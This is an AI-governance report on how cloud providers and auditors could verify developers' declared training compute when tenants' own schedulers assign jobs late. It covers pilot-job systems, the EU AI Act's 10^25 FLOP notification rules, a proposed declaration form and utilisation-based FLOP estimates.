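# Verifying which workloads run on shared cloud compute when jobs are assigned late

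## What a cloud provider sees when jobs are assigned late

Workload verification means finding out what a set of computer chips did over some period and comparing that with what their user declared. In AI governance, these chips are AI accelerators, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), which developers use by the thousand to build and run large AI models. Many developers rent them from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centres. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use these providers as intermediaries, since they already keep records on their large customers and meter their use.

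A practical difficulty with the proposal is that providers often rent out generic capacity, and the customer (the tenant) later uses its own software to decide what runs there. The provider can then tell from its records who held which machines and for how long, but not what the machines computed.

Heim and colleagues use "workload" to mean a computational task: a specific piece of software together with the hardware it runs on. Training an AI model is one kind of workload. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training software feeds it an example, computes an output (the forward pass), works back through the model to calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass), and repeats this over an enormous dataset. Inference is the use of the finished model and needs only the forward pass. According to Rahman and Tajdari (2026) in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With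 Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so training on an example takes roughly three times the arithmetic of running the model on it once.

That arithmetic is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each typically a multiplication or an addition of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP performed, not the rate. Rules that require developers to declare large training runs usually set their thresholds in FLOP. US Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

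Developers use accelerators for more than training and inference. Heim and colleagues divide a model's life into design (experiments with architectures and data), training, enhancement (further training on smaller datasets, such as fine-tuning) and deployment. The same chips can serve all four stages, and the work consists largely of the same matrix multiplications, so a provider cannot distinguish the stages by counting chip-hours.

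### Early and late binding

A slot is a generic unit of rented capacity. It may be a whole node (one computer, often with several accelerators), a single GPU, or a share of a GPU. A payload is the code and data that a user wants to run. Binding is the decision to put a given payload in a given slot, and the timing of that decision matters a great deal for verification.

Scientific computing has dealt with late assignment for more than twenty years, and its terms apply here. A pilot job is a placeholder program that claims a slot on a machine, brings no scientific work of its own, and then fetches payloads to run there. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Pilot-Job Systems* (Turilli, Santcroos and Jha, 2015) distinguishes early binding, in which a task is assigned to the pilot before the pilot starts running, from late binding, in which the task is assigned afterwards.

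Particle physicists built several pilot systems between about 2001 and 2006 for the computing grid of the Large Hadron Collider, a federation of data centres at many institutions. PanDA served the ATLAS experiment, DIRAC served LHCb, and GlideinWMS served CMS. They differ in detail, but a pilot job goes roughly like this:

1. The pilot system submits a placeholder to a data centre's queue. The centre's batch scheduler, the program that hands out machines to waiting jobs, treats it as an ordinary job that wants so many processors for so many hours.
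2. When capacity comes free, the batch scheduler starts the placeholder. The pilot now holds a slot.
3. The pilot checks the machine and prepares the environment. Habib, Roser and colleagues (2015), in *High Energy Physics Forum for Computational Excellence*, mention a test of the outbound network connection. A GlideinWMS pilot also detects the processors, memory, disk and GPUs and reports them, according to Mambelli and Swaminathan (2025), in *GlideinBenchmark*.
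4. The pilot advertises the slot as ready, and the pilot system matches a waiting payload to it. PanDA does the matching on a central server, DIRAC on the machine itself.
5. The pilot fetches the payload with its input data and starts it. In the PanDA setup that *Enabling and Optimizing Pilot Jobs using Xen based Virtual Machines* (2009) describes, a script on the machine sends the pilot periodic status updates, and the pilot forwards them to PanDA's server.
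6. When the payload ends, the pilot fetches another, for as long as it holds the slot and there is work waiting. A GlideinWMS pilot can also run several payloads side by side.

The data centre's scheduler handles only the submission and start of the placeholder. The pilot and servers run by the users handle the matching, the download and every later payload. Turilli and colleagues call it a defining characteristic of pilot systems that the pilot system, not the host machine's scheduler, dispatches the tasks. The host's accounting records could therefore list one two-day job when the users ran two hundred short ones.

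Even with early binding, where a pilot system picks the payload before its placeholder starts, the host receives only the placeholder. The payload enters the host's queue only when users submit it there directly, without a pilot.

Grids adopted pilots for convenience, and nothing in the literature suggests that anyone wanted to hide work. Before pilots, somebody had to choose a site's queue for each job in advance. Choosing well required what *Discovering Job Preemptions in the Open Science Grid* (2018) calls "impossibly-accurate" modelling of queues and site reliability. A pilot waits in the queue as a placeholder, and once it runs, each payload can start without joining the host's queue again. A pilot that fails its checks does not join the pool, so a broken machine never receives a payload. Habib and colleagues credit this validation with removing a very large fraction of the failures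 that users would otherwise have had to handle. They add that a pilot is a useful place for diagnostics and logging, though the logs are then held in the users' system, not the host's. Turilli and colleagues report that by 2015 communities on the Open Science Grid (a federation of research computing centres) were using more than 700 million processor-hours a year through pilot systems, and ATLAS was processing up to a million jobs a day with them.

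### The same pattern on a GPU cloud

A virtual machine can also serve as the placeholder on a machine that has no batch queue, as Turilli and colleagues point out. Physicists have worked this way on commercial clouds. Mambelli and Swaminathan describe HEPCloud, a pilot-based system that has chosen among the machine types Amazon rents out to get the most performance for its money. The payload that runs on the rented machine comes from the experiment's own pool.

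An AI developer that reserves a cluster does much the same on a larger scale, though it may not call the reservation a "pilot". Heim and colleagues found that providers bill on-demand nodes in units from seconds to hours and reserved nodes in units from days to months. A tenant may run thousands of jobs over a reservation of several months, and the contract doesn't specify any of them. The tenant runs its own scheduler on the nodes, and that scheduler assigns the jobs. The documentation of three such schedulers (Slurm, Kubernetes and Ray) shows that the layer underneath needs little information about the jobs.

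Slurm is an open-source scheduler for Linux clusters. On every node it runs a small background program that, like a pilot, waits for work, executes it, returns the status and waits for more. SchedMD, Slurm's developer, compares this program to a remote shell. Slurm also allows further late binding inside a job. After it has assigned nodes to a user, the user can start "job steps" on them in any configuration, such as one step across all the nodes or several independent steps on parts of them. Slurm's controller issues the credential that authorises each step, so Slurm's administrator can find out which user started which steps on which nodes. The cloud provider takes no part in this authorisation. Even the administrator may have no history to consult afterwards, because the accounting database is optional.

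Kubernetes schedules pods. A pod is one or more containers (programs packaged with what they need to run) that are placed on the same node. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the scheduler watches for new pods without a node, filters out the nodes that cannot meet a pod's requirements, scores the rest, and reports its choice to the cluster's central server, a step called "binding". The nodes may have been in the cluster for weeks by then. The documentation lists resource requirements, hardware and policy constraints, and data location among the factors in the choice, but not the program's purpose. Tenants can also replace the standard scheduler with one they wrote themselves.

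Ray spreads a program over many machines. One head node coordinates the worker nodes, which "serve only to run user code", according to Ray's *Key Concepts* for clusters. Users submit jobs to a cluster that is already running. According to Ray's *Key Concepts* for its programming library, a programmer can specify how many CPUs and GPUs each task in a job needs, and the scheduler uses those requests to distribute the tasks.

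Ray can also run inside Kubernetes or Slurm, which nests one late binding in another. On Kubernetes, each Ray node is a pod, so Kubernetes places a Ray worker without handling the tasks that will later run in it. In Ray's *Deploying on Slurm*, the user requests whole nodes, and Ray then finds and manages all the resources on them. The sample script requests four nodes under the job name "my-workload" and starts one Ray process on each. Its launch command includes the name of the Python file that Ray will run, simple-trainer.py, but the user can give that file any name. If the user starts the Ray cluster first and submits jobs to it afterwards, as Ray recommends for jobs in general, Slurm doesn't receive even a file name.

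Three assignments can thus separate a provider's contract from a payload. The provider assigns nodes to the tenant, Slurm assigns some of those nodes to one user's job, and Ray assigns tasks to processors within the job. At each step, the software can handle the request for resources without information about its purpose.

### What each party can observe

Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of large and small ones. All providers hold billing data, which covers the hardware a customer requested and the hours of use, and customers can hardly falsify it. Providers also commonly collect data on power consumption and network traffic between nodes, because they need both for maintenance. Some also use existing tools to record how busy the accelerators' cores and memory are. By design, providers typically cannot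 inspect or retain code, training data or hyperparameters (the settings of a training run). Their terms of service allow access to customer data only with permission, under legal compulsion or to keep the cluster working properly.

The table covers a tenant that runs its own scheduler, and combines those findings with inferences from the scheduler documentation. The auditor is whoever checks the declaration, such as a regulator or a firm working for one.

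| Layer | Provider | Tenant | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation: a number of nodes for a period | Customer identity, hardware type, number of nodes, hours, bill | The same contract and bill | Copies from either party, which should agree |
| Node: one computer with its accelerators | Power draw and traffic between nodes; at some providers also core and memory activity | Its own readings from inside the node | Whatever readings the provider has kept |
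| Slot: the unit that the tenant's scheduler hands out | No direct view; at most, changes in a node's activity | Which job held which slot, for which user and when, if the tenant switched accounting on | The tenant's log, on trust until something independent supports it |
| Payload: the code and data | Normally nothing | Everything | Nothing, unless the tenant discloses it or special hardware can vouch for it |

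The provider can see how a slot is used, but not which jobs run inside it. It may have good evidence that a node drew close to full power from Tuesday to Friday and still be unable to tell whether the node ran one job or forty.

What a provider can see changes when it runs the scheduler itself. Cloud companies sell access at several levels. Heim and colleagues focus on infrastructure as a service, where the customer gets machines and decides what to do with them. They also include some platform services, if these leave the customer enough freedom. They exclude software as a service, where the customer uses a model that the provider has configured. There, the provider knows the software because it chose it, and the customer only sends requests.

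Managed scheduling lies between these. If customers submit their jobs to a scheduler that the provider operates, the provider's software binds each job to its nodes, and the provider can record the job's account, nodes and times. That fills the slot row of the table. The payload row stays mostly empty, because a scheduler can run a program given only the program and its resource requirements, without anyone understanding what the program does. Late binding can also recur one level above the provider's scheduler. A customer may submit a single long job that only starts a Ray cluster, then feed work to that cluster for a month. The provider's log would correctly show one job, but it would not list the work sent to the cluster.

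### One allocation, three histories

Heim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a customer that holds a set of accelerator nodes for some time. The customer might use all of them for one large training run, for several small training runs, or for deployment, where a finished model answers requests. In all three cases, the allocation record lists the same customer, nodes, and start and end dates.

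To see why this matters for a threshold, let B be the total number of operations the tenant's hardware could perform during the reservation.

- A tenant that devotes everything to one run can put up to B FLOP into a single model.
- A tenant that divides the capacity evenly among k separate models can put at most B/k into each.
- A tenant that only serves a finished model may use all of B and train nothing.

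If the threshold lies between B/k and B, the single run may be reportable and the other two histories are not, but all three tenants receive identical invoices. The total is only an upper bound on any one workload, as Heim and colleagues say of such estimates.

Real use will often mix the three. A tenant can train for six weeks, run experiments for two and serve customers for the rest, or do all of these at once on different nodes. The tenant may not have decided what to run when it signed the contract.

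The allocation record still carries some information. Heim and colleagues judged that a customer who asked in 2024 for tens of thousands of accelerators on a high-bandwidth network was much more likely than other customers to be planning large-scale training. The record can also rule out a reportable run if B is below the threshold, unless the tenant continued the run on hardware elsewhere. This excludes small tenants, and Heim and colleagues say that only a small number of any provider's customers could train a frontier model. For those few, the record doesn't show whether a reportable run took place, so an auditor needs evidence from closer to the payload.

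### Whom the auditor has to trust

The value of such evidence depends on who produced it and who could have altered it. Three situations recur in verification proposals, and a check that works in one may be worthless in another.

Late binding causes trouble even when a tenant declares its workloads honestly. When the tenant signs a reservation, it can state a purpose, but it cannot list payloads that nobody has chosen yet. Afterwards, it may find gaps in its records because Slurm's accounting was off for a month, or because a hundred different experiments ran inside Ray jobs with the same name. The auditor then faces incomplete evidence rather than deceit, and the tenant will want to fill the gaps without handing over its code and data.

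A tenant that misdeclares its workload has reason to tamper with whatever it controls. In Rahman and Tajdari's threat model, the tenant controls the software in its own user space, but not the host operating system, the hypervisor (the program that divides a physical machine into virtual ones) or the hardware. Readings that the provider takes from those lower layers therefore remain useful, although the tenant can try to shape them by changing how its workload behaves. The auditor has to treat scheduler logs, job names and everything else in the tenant's column of the table as claims to be tested. The tenant may disguise training as inference or as something unrelated to AI. It may also use compute structuring, for example by splitting one training run among several providers so that no single provider sees enough of it to report. All this assumes that the provider controls the lower layers.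 A tenant that rents bare machines, with no hypervisor, may control the operating system as well.

The hardest case is an operator who is also the developer. Heim and colleagues count in-house data centres as compute providers so that an AI company cannot escape the rules by classing its own use as internal. They observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI research was happening at or with the largest cloud companies. In this case, the provider and tenant columns of the table describe the same party. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the operator controls the full software stack and can also modify the scheduling. Even simple readings of a chip's activity are then usable only if the hardware prevents the operator from switching them off, changing their values or sending invented ones to the monitor, and software alone cannot guarantee that.

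*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) defines the task for this case most precisely. A Prover, who operates a cluster, must show a Verifier, who audits it, that no undeclared workloads ran there. The Verifier must first establish that the Prover could not have tampered with how the evidence was produced, and then that the Prover's claims are accurate and consistent with one another. The Prover also needs assurance that the Verifier's equipment will not extract proprietary information. This case includes a cloud provider that colludes with its tenant, since together they control everything that an operator-developer controls alone.

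## What a compute declaration has to say, and who must make one

Every check an auditor makes tests a claim by the tenant. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules for one such claim, requiring developers to report how much computation they used to build a model. Cloud providers instead record which nodes a tenant used and for how many hours, so a declaration must relate the computation to those records before anyone can check it.

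### The EU notification duty

The Act uses "provider" for a company that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Below, "developer" means that company, and "provider" still means the cloud provider.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk" if training it takes more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Its developer must then evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count the FLOP and when to report them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission follows the guidelines when it enforces the Act, which gave it the power to fine developers from 2 August 2026.

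Developers plan large runs and reserve compute for them well ahead, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before starting the large pre-training run, which gives a model its general abilities by training it on a huge dataset. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it doesn't, the developer must keep tracking the total for the rest of the model's life and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total has passed the threshold or will pass it.

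The notification gives the number of FLOP to two significant figures and describes how the developer estimated it. The Commission's list of contents does not include the data centre, the cloud provider or the dates of the run, and the cloud provider has no part in the procedure. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the company, but it would first have to find out about the model. Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU, US and UK approaches in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that all relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

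The company that must notify may not be the one that rents the slots. If company A hires company B to build a model and then releases it, A must notify, though B's name may be on the cloud invoice. A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning falls below that threshold. A run above 10^25 FLOP may need no notification if the developer never puts the model on the EU market.

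Even an honest developer can misjudge whether its total is over the threshold. The European Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have a true total of 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, but its estimate gives it no reason to notify. Estimates from about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP up to the threshold all have this problem. An auditor would want to see totals in this range, so a declaration to the cloud provider should also include totals below the threshold.

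The threshold may change, since the Commission can amend it without a new act of parliament. Ansari, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended 10^26 FLOP in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update and that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. If the threshold changes, a declaration that gives the actual amount of compute will be more useful than one that only places a model above or below the old threshold.

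The guidelines may have changed too. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists guidelines on general-purpose models dated 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the 2025 version. The date may be a misprint, but a developer preparing a notification should check.

### What counts as training compute

The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines apply the rule to the 10^25 threshold as follows:

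| Work done in a slot | Does it count towards the model's total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating training data that the developer keeps private | Yes, including samples it throws away |
| Training other weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the model, for example for safety | No |
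| Experiments that contribute only through what researchers learn from them | No |
| Training the "parent" model in distillation, where a new model learns to imitate an existing one | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores outputs | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

The last row shows how a legal total can differ from the amount of arithmetic the chips did. Training software often discards intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputes them when the backward pass needs them. If it recomputes all of them, the chips perform a second forward pass. When a backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, the chips do the equivalent of four forward passes, but the developer has to count only three. A perfect meter on the chip would then read a third higher than the legal total.

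Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The model generates many attempts at a task, which is ordinary inference. A program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The guidelines don't mention these attempts by name, but the general rule and the treatment of discarded samples both suggest that developers should count them. Scoring is less clear because the guidelines exclude the compute for training a reward model but don't address the compute for running it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, explicitly counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. It also places its duties on developers.

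Generating synthetic data can easily take more compute than training on it. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best ten, and must count the compute used to generate all 100. Suppose the samples are equally long and the same model generates them and trains on them. If generating a sample takes one unit of compute, training on it takes about three. Generation then takes 100 units and training about 30, so roughly 77% of the countable compute is text generation. A cloud provider could mistake this generation for a chatbot serving users.

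Some compute hours can't be classified when they are used. If a developer generates a dataset in March and trains on it in June, the March hours count toward the declared total. They don't count if the experiment fails and the developer drops the whole dataset, or if the data is publicly accessible. The machines do the same work in each case, so even complete records from March would not show how many FLOP to declare for that month.

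### From slot-hours to a model's total

A provider's bill covers one customer's machines for one period, but a model's total compute can include work done on several customers' machines over several years. Under the guidelines, a model's life starts with its large pre-training run, and everything the developer does to it afterwards counts as part of the same model.

Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training at one provider, then moves the weights to another and spends 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the developer must notify, although neither provider has hosted 10^25 FLOP of work. The developer may have switched providers for a cheaper contract, but a tenant engaged in compute structuring could produce the same records. If a different company had done the second stage, the one-third test would apply instead, and that company would meet it,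 because a third of 8 × 10^24 is about 2.7 × 10^24.

It helps to write the count down as a sum over jobs. Let c(j) be the countable FLOP of job j. Then the total for a model m is

C(m) = sum of c(j) over all jobs j in the ancestry of m,

with each job counted once. The ancestry contains every job that trained m. If m started from existing weights, the ancestry of those weights belongs to it as well. So do the jobs that generated private training data for m, but the earlier training of the model that generated the data does not, because the guidelines exclude parent models in distillation. A declaration thus has to distinguish between a job that supplied weights and a job that supplied data.

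The sum also shows why a tenant's hours can't be divided between its models. If two models learn from the same private dataset, the job that generated it belongs to both ancestries, so the models' totals can add up to more FLOP than the hardware performed. Evaluation and serving also use hours that don't count toward any model's total.

### The cloud provider's part

US policy came closer to involving cloud providers. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report large training runs, how they protected the model weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. Owners of clusters with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second had to report the clusters' locations. A cluster at that threshold could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full theoretical speed. The order also required the Department of Commerce to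 propose rules under which US cloud providers would report foreign customers who used more than 10^26 operations to train a model.

The department published its proposal in January 2024. According to Heim and colleagues, it would have required US providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes covering every foreign customer and to report the large training runs. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order a year later, which removed the instruction to require the training reports. Ansari takes the order as proof that reporting by cloud providers is operationally feasible. The order is thin evidence of that for customers' training runs, since the rule never took effect under it.

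Customer identification means establishing which legal entity is behind an account and who ultimately owns that entity. The idea comes from banking, where it is called "know your customer". *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) recommended it for customers above a compute threshold. At the time, US export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but didn't stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips through the cloud. Heim and Egan opposed a blanket ban, partly because it could push customers towards less regulated countries. They also noted that a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, which a seller can't do once a chip has been exported. Under their plan, providers would refuse above-threshold compute to companies on the US government's restricted list and report every six months how much compute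 they had contracted to each region.

Providers already collect names, bank details, internet addresses and sometimes identity documents. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this. They suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. Such checks would be manageable because so few customers rent at frontier scale. An auditor with reliable identities can add up the hours that one company has bought through several accounts, but still needs the company's declaration to know which models those hours were used for.

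Heim and colleagues want providers to do more than identify customers, and describe four roles for them. As securers, providers protect customers' models and data from theft. As record keepers, they keep information about customers and their hardware use that investigators can consult after an incident. As verifiers, they check whether customers' activities match what they reported. As enforcers, they limit or cut off access when a customer breaks the rules. Cutting off an account is easy, but a provider currently can't block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

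Heim and colleagues imagine a rule that developers must notify the government before training above some threshold. A large customer would declare to its provider what it used the compute for, such as several small models rather than one big one. As verifier, the provider would compare this declaration with the actual usage and pass any inconsistency on for investigation. Before releasing the machines for a large run, the provider could also ask for proof that the developer had notified the government.

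Heim and colleagues compare this with tax audits, in which an authority closely checks a selection of returns without having to watch every transaction. They would accept spot checks for less risky activities and reserve continuous monitoring for riskier ones. The argument for combining declarations with checks is strong when jobs are assigned late, because a declaration gives the provider one stated history to test against its readings, although the tenant can still choose a false history that fits them.

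### A form for the declaration

The form below for declaring late-assigned work combines the EU rules on counting with the records of a typical cluster. It is original to this report; neither the EU guidelines nor Heim and colleagues prescribe one. The tenant fills in one entry per payload.

| Field | What the tenant states | What the provider can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation | Contract number, nodes, start and end | Its own billing records |
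| Responsible developer | The company that will release the model, if different from the tenant | Customer identification, in part |
| Payload hash | A fingerprint of the code and its settings | Nothing in its ordinary records |
| Class of work | Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, data generation, testing, serving users, experiments or non-AI work | Power and network readings, roughly |
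| Model lineage | The model's name, the jobs that supplied its weights or private data, and the FLOP carried over | Earlier declarations |
| Checkpoints in and out | Fingerprints of the weights that the job loaded and saved | Declarations for the jobs before and after |
| Hours | The slots used, with start and end times | Billed hours, as an upper limit |
| Estimated FLOP | The FLOP performed, the part that counts, and the method of estimation | The most that the hardware could have performed |

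The fingerprints are cryptographic hashes, which are short strings that a standard function computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash. A tenant can therefore hand over the hash of its training code without revealing the code. If an auditor later sees the code under a confidentiality agreement, they can compare hashes to check whether it is the code the tenant declared.

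The tenant has to hash the last program that a scheduler assigns, and the entry should describe that program. If the payload only starts a Ray cluster and waits for work, its hash covers the launcher and none of the programs that run afterwards. The hash should also cover the settings, because the same code may train a model or only test it, depending on how the user starts it.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Auditors can use checkpoint hashes to link the entries in a declaration. If one job saves a checkpoint and another loads one with the same hash, the two jobs belong to the same lineage. If a job loads a checkpoint that no declared job has saved, the weights came from somewhere else or the tenant left a job out, and the auditor can ask which. A dishonest tenant could avoid the question by declaring that the job started from scratch, and the auditor couldn't detect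 that lie from hashes the tenant supplied.

The last field needs two numbers because the hardware performs some FLOP, such as recomputation, that are excluded from the count the Commission needs. The provider's readings relate to all the FLOP performed, so if the tenant gave only the counted FLOP, an honest declaration would seem to leave work unexplained.

A tenant that runs thousands of small jobs can't reasonably describe each one. It could pool all jobs below, say, 10^22 FLOP into one line per class of work and per model. Each line must still include the total compute, since a thousand jobs of that size add up to 10^25 FLOP.

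### When to file it

At reservation, the tenant knows the contract, the responsible developer and usually its plans for any large run. Under the EU rules, a developer should also have an estimate by then. Filing at this point lets the provider ask about the notification before it hands over the machines. But the tenant can't supply payload hashes for jobs that nobody has written yet, and its plans may change. The filing is therefore a statement of intent, and an auditor should not treat a departure from it as evidence of deceit.

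When the tenant's scheduler assigns a payload to a slot, software can automatically record the payload hash, the starting checkpoint and the intended class of work. The main advantage of declaring at this point is that the tenant commits itself before it knows which jobs an auditor will inspect. It can't later swap in a more innocent program without changing the hash. However, the hours, the final checkpoint and the FLOP aren't available yet. The number of filings may also be enormous, and the provider would learn from their timing how the developer organises its research.

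A tenant that files at the end of a period can complete every field and correct the class of work where plans changed. By then it can also see its own logs and the provider's invoice, so a dishonest tenant can write a declaration to fit them. If filings are monthly, a model might pass 10^25 FLOP on the second day of the month, and the EU's two-week deadline could expire before anyone had added up the jobs.

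These strengths complement one another, so the tenant could file something at each point. It would submit a short plan at reservation and a full declaration every two weeks. In between, its scheduler would record each assignment, and the tenant would send the provider a single hash of each day's list. The hash reveals nothing about the jobs, but an auditor who later receives the list can use the hash to tell whether the tenant has changed it. The hash doesn't prove that the list was complete or true when the tenant made it.

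### Privacy and burden

Even without code or data, a reader could learn from the completed form how many models a company is building, how large they are and how much compute it uses for reinforcement learning. Some cloud companies develop their own models or have close financial ties to a developer, so a tenant might be describing its research to a competitor. Heim and colleagues would let providers keep most information to themselves and alert the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This limits what the government learns, but a provider that competes with the tenant would still see the declaration. The tenant could instead give the full declaration to an independent auditor and only the daily hashes to the provider. The auditor would then need the provider's readings to make the comparison.

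Tenants may also worry about foreign governments. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services when directed. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation offer tenants limited protection because they mainly cover individuals and place fewer limits on information about companies.

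One objection to reporting duties is that they cost small companies proportionally more and could strengthen the largest cloud providers. This objection applied especially to the 2024 US proposal, which covered all foreign customers regardless of what they rented. Heim and colleagues answer that rules for frontier AI should apply only to the few customers with enough compute to matter. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for finding these customers at little expense. The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the regulatory threshold, without looking at code or data. A customer below the first warning level would file nothing.

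For the remaining tenants, most of the form takes little effort because a scheduler already handles the slots and times and can compute the hashes. Lineage and class of work take more. Someone at the company has to know which dataset went into which model, possibly months after the job that generated the dataset. An EU developer near the threshold needs that information for its own count anyway, but a company that only rents machines for weather forecasting does not. Such a company should be able to declare non-AI work without filling in the model fields.

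## Metering how much compute the slots could have delivered

A provider can start checking a declaration with its own invoices. Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much compute a customer used on a cluster, and describe two methods. The theoretical estimate is based on which hardware the customer held and for how long, and the empirical estimate is based on measurements of what the hardware did. The developer can also calculate the number of operations from the size of its model and its training data.

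### Chips, seconds and peak speed

The European Commission gives developers this formula for the theoretical estimate:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips and L is the number of seconds the developer used them. H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak that the work achieved. If the number of chips changes, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results. A provider can do the same calculation from its bills, but it has to assume a value for U.

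Suppose a tenant reserves 16,384 H100s (an NVIDIA accelerator) for 90 days, or 35.4 million GPU-hours. Meta used the same number to train Llama 3.1 405B, according to Erben and colleagues. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) in BF16, a 16-bit number format, for dense arithmetic, in which the chip multiplies every number in a matrix. NVIDIA's datasheet also lists a peak twice as high for matrices in which half the numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern, and using that figure by mistake doubles the estimate.

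At the dense peak, the reservation could deliver

16,384 × 7,776,000 s × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s = 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP.

No real job reaches this maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. At 40% utilisation, the total is 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

The tenant declares that it used 15% of the GPU-hours to train one model and the rest to serve users and run experiments, which don't count towards any model's total. At 40% utilisation, the declared training comes to 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's notification threshold of 10^25. The tenant would have reached the threshold with 19.8% of the hours. The difference is 4.8 percentage points, or 1.7 million GPU-hours, equivalent to running the whole cluster for a little over four days or about 800 of its chips for all 90 days.

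Whether the tenant should have notified the Commission depends on those 1.7 million hours. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) want data centres to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation, which here would mean fewer than 1.7 million. Honest error would not use up this margin, since even the 30% error that the Commission tolerates would raise the declared total only to 9.8 × 10^24, still below the notification threshold.

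### What utilisation does to the result

The 40% is an assumption. The table shows the same reservation at other values.

| Utilisation | Whole reservation (FLOP) | Declared 15% of hours (FLOP) | Share of hours that reaches 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 39.7% |
| 30% | 3.8 × 10^25 | 5.7 × 10^24 | 26.5% |
| 40% | 5.0 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^24 | 19.8% |
| 50% | 6.3 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 15.9% |
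| 60% | 7.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 13.2% |

At 53% efficiency, the declared hours alone are enough to reach the threshold. A tenant could therefore report every hour correctly and still hide a notifiable model by understating its training efficiency.

All the values in the table are plausible, since Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for training language models at 20–60%. Llama 3.1 achieved 38–43% on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), so 40% is a reasonable guess for a large, well-run training job. The European Commission assumes 50% in its H100 example.

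Some stages of training fall far below that range. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a much smaller project, which took about 250,000 GPU-hours. Its developers measured about 8% utilisation in the middle stage, which they attribute to how they processed and masked the data. They also report low utilisation in the final stages, where the model generates text and the chips often wait for one another. A provider that applies a flat 40% to a tenant doing mostly reinforcement learning will probably overestimate the tenant's compute by a lot. Using a separate value for each stage would be more accurate, but the provider would have to ask the tenant when each stage began.

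Published estimates can also depend on an unstated peak. Heim and colleagues write that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to perform 10^26 operations. At a peak of 989 TFLOP/s per chip, that hardware would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 chips would be enough for 10^26. Their figure implies a peak of about 630 TFLOP/s per chip, but they give no peak alongside it. An estimate is hard to check without its peak, so a declaration should state both H and U.

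### What the number format does

Chips work faster when each number takes up fewer bits. According to Erben and colleagues, FP8, an 8-bit format, typically doubles peak speed compared with a 16-bit format. In 2025 they wrote that 16 bits was still the industry standard for training, at least in published work, but that FP8 showed promise.

The invoice doesn't show which format the tenant used, but the choice matters because the European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, recommends the same. If the tenant trained in FP8 and still achieved 40% of the higher peak, it would have performed 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in its declared 15% of hours, and 9.9% of the hours would have been enough to cross the threshold. In practice FP8 may less than double the speed, but a speed-up of about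 a third would be enough to cross the threshold in the declared hours.

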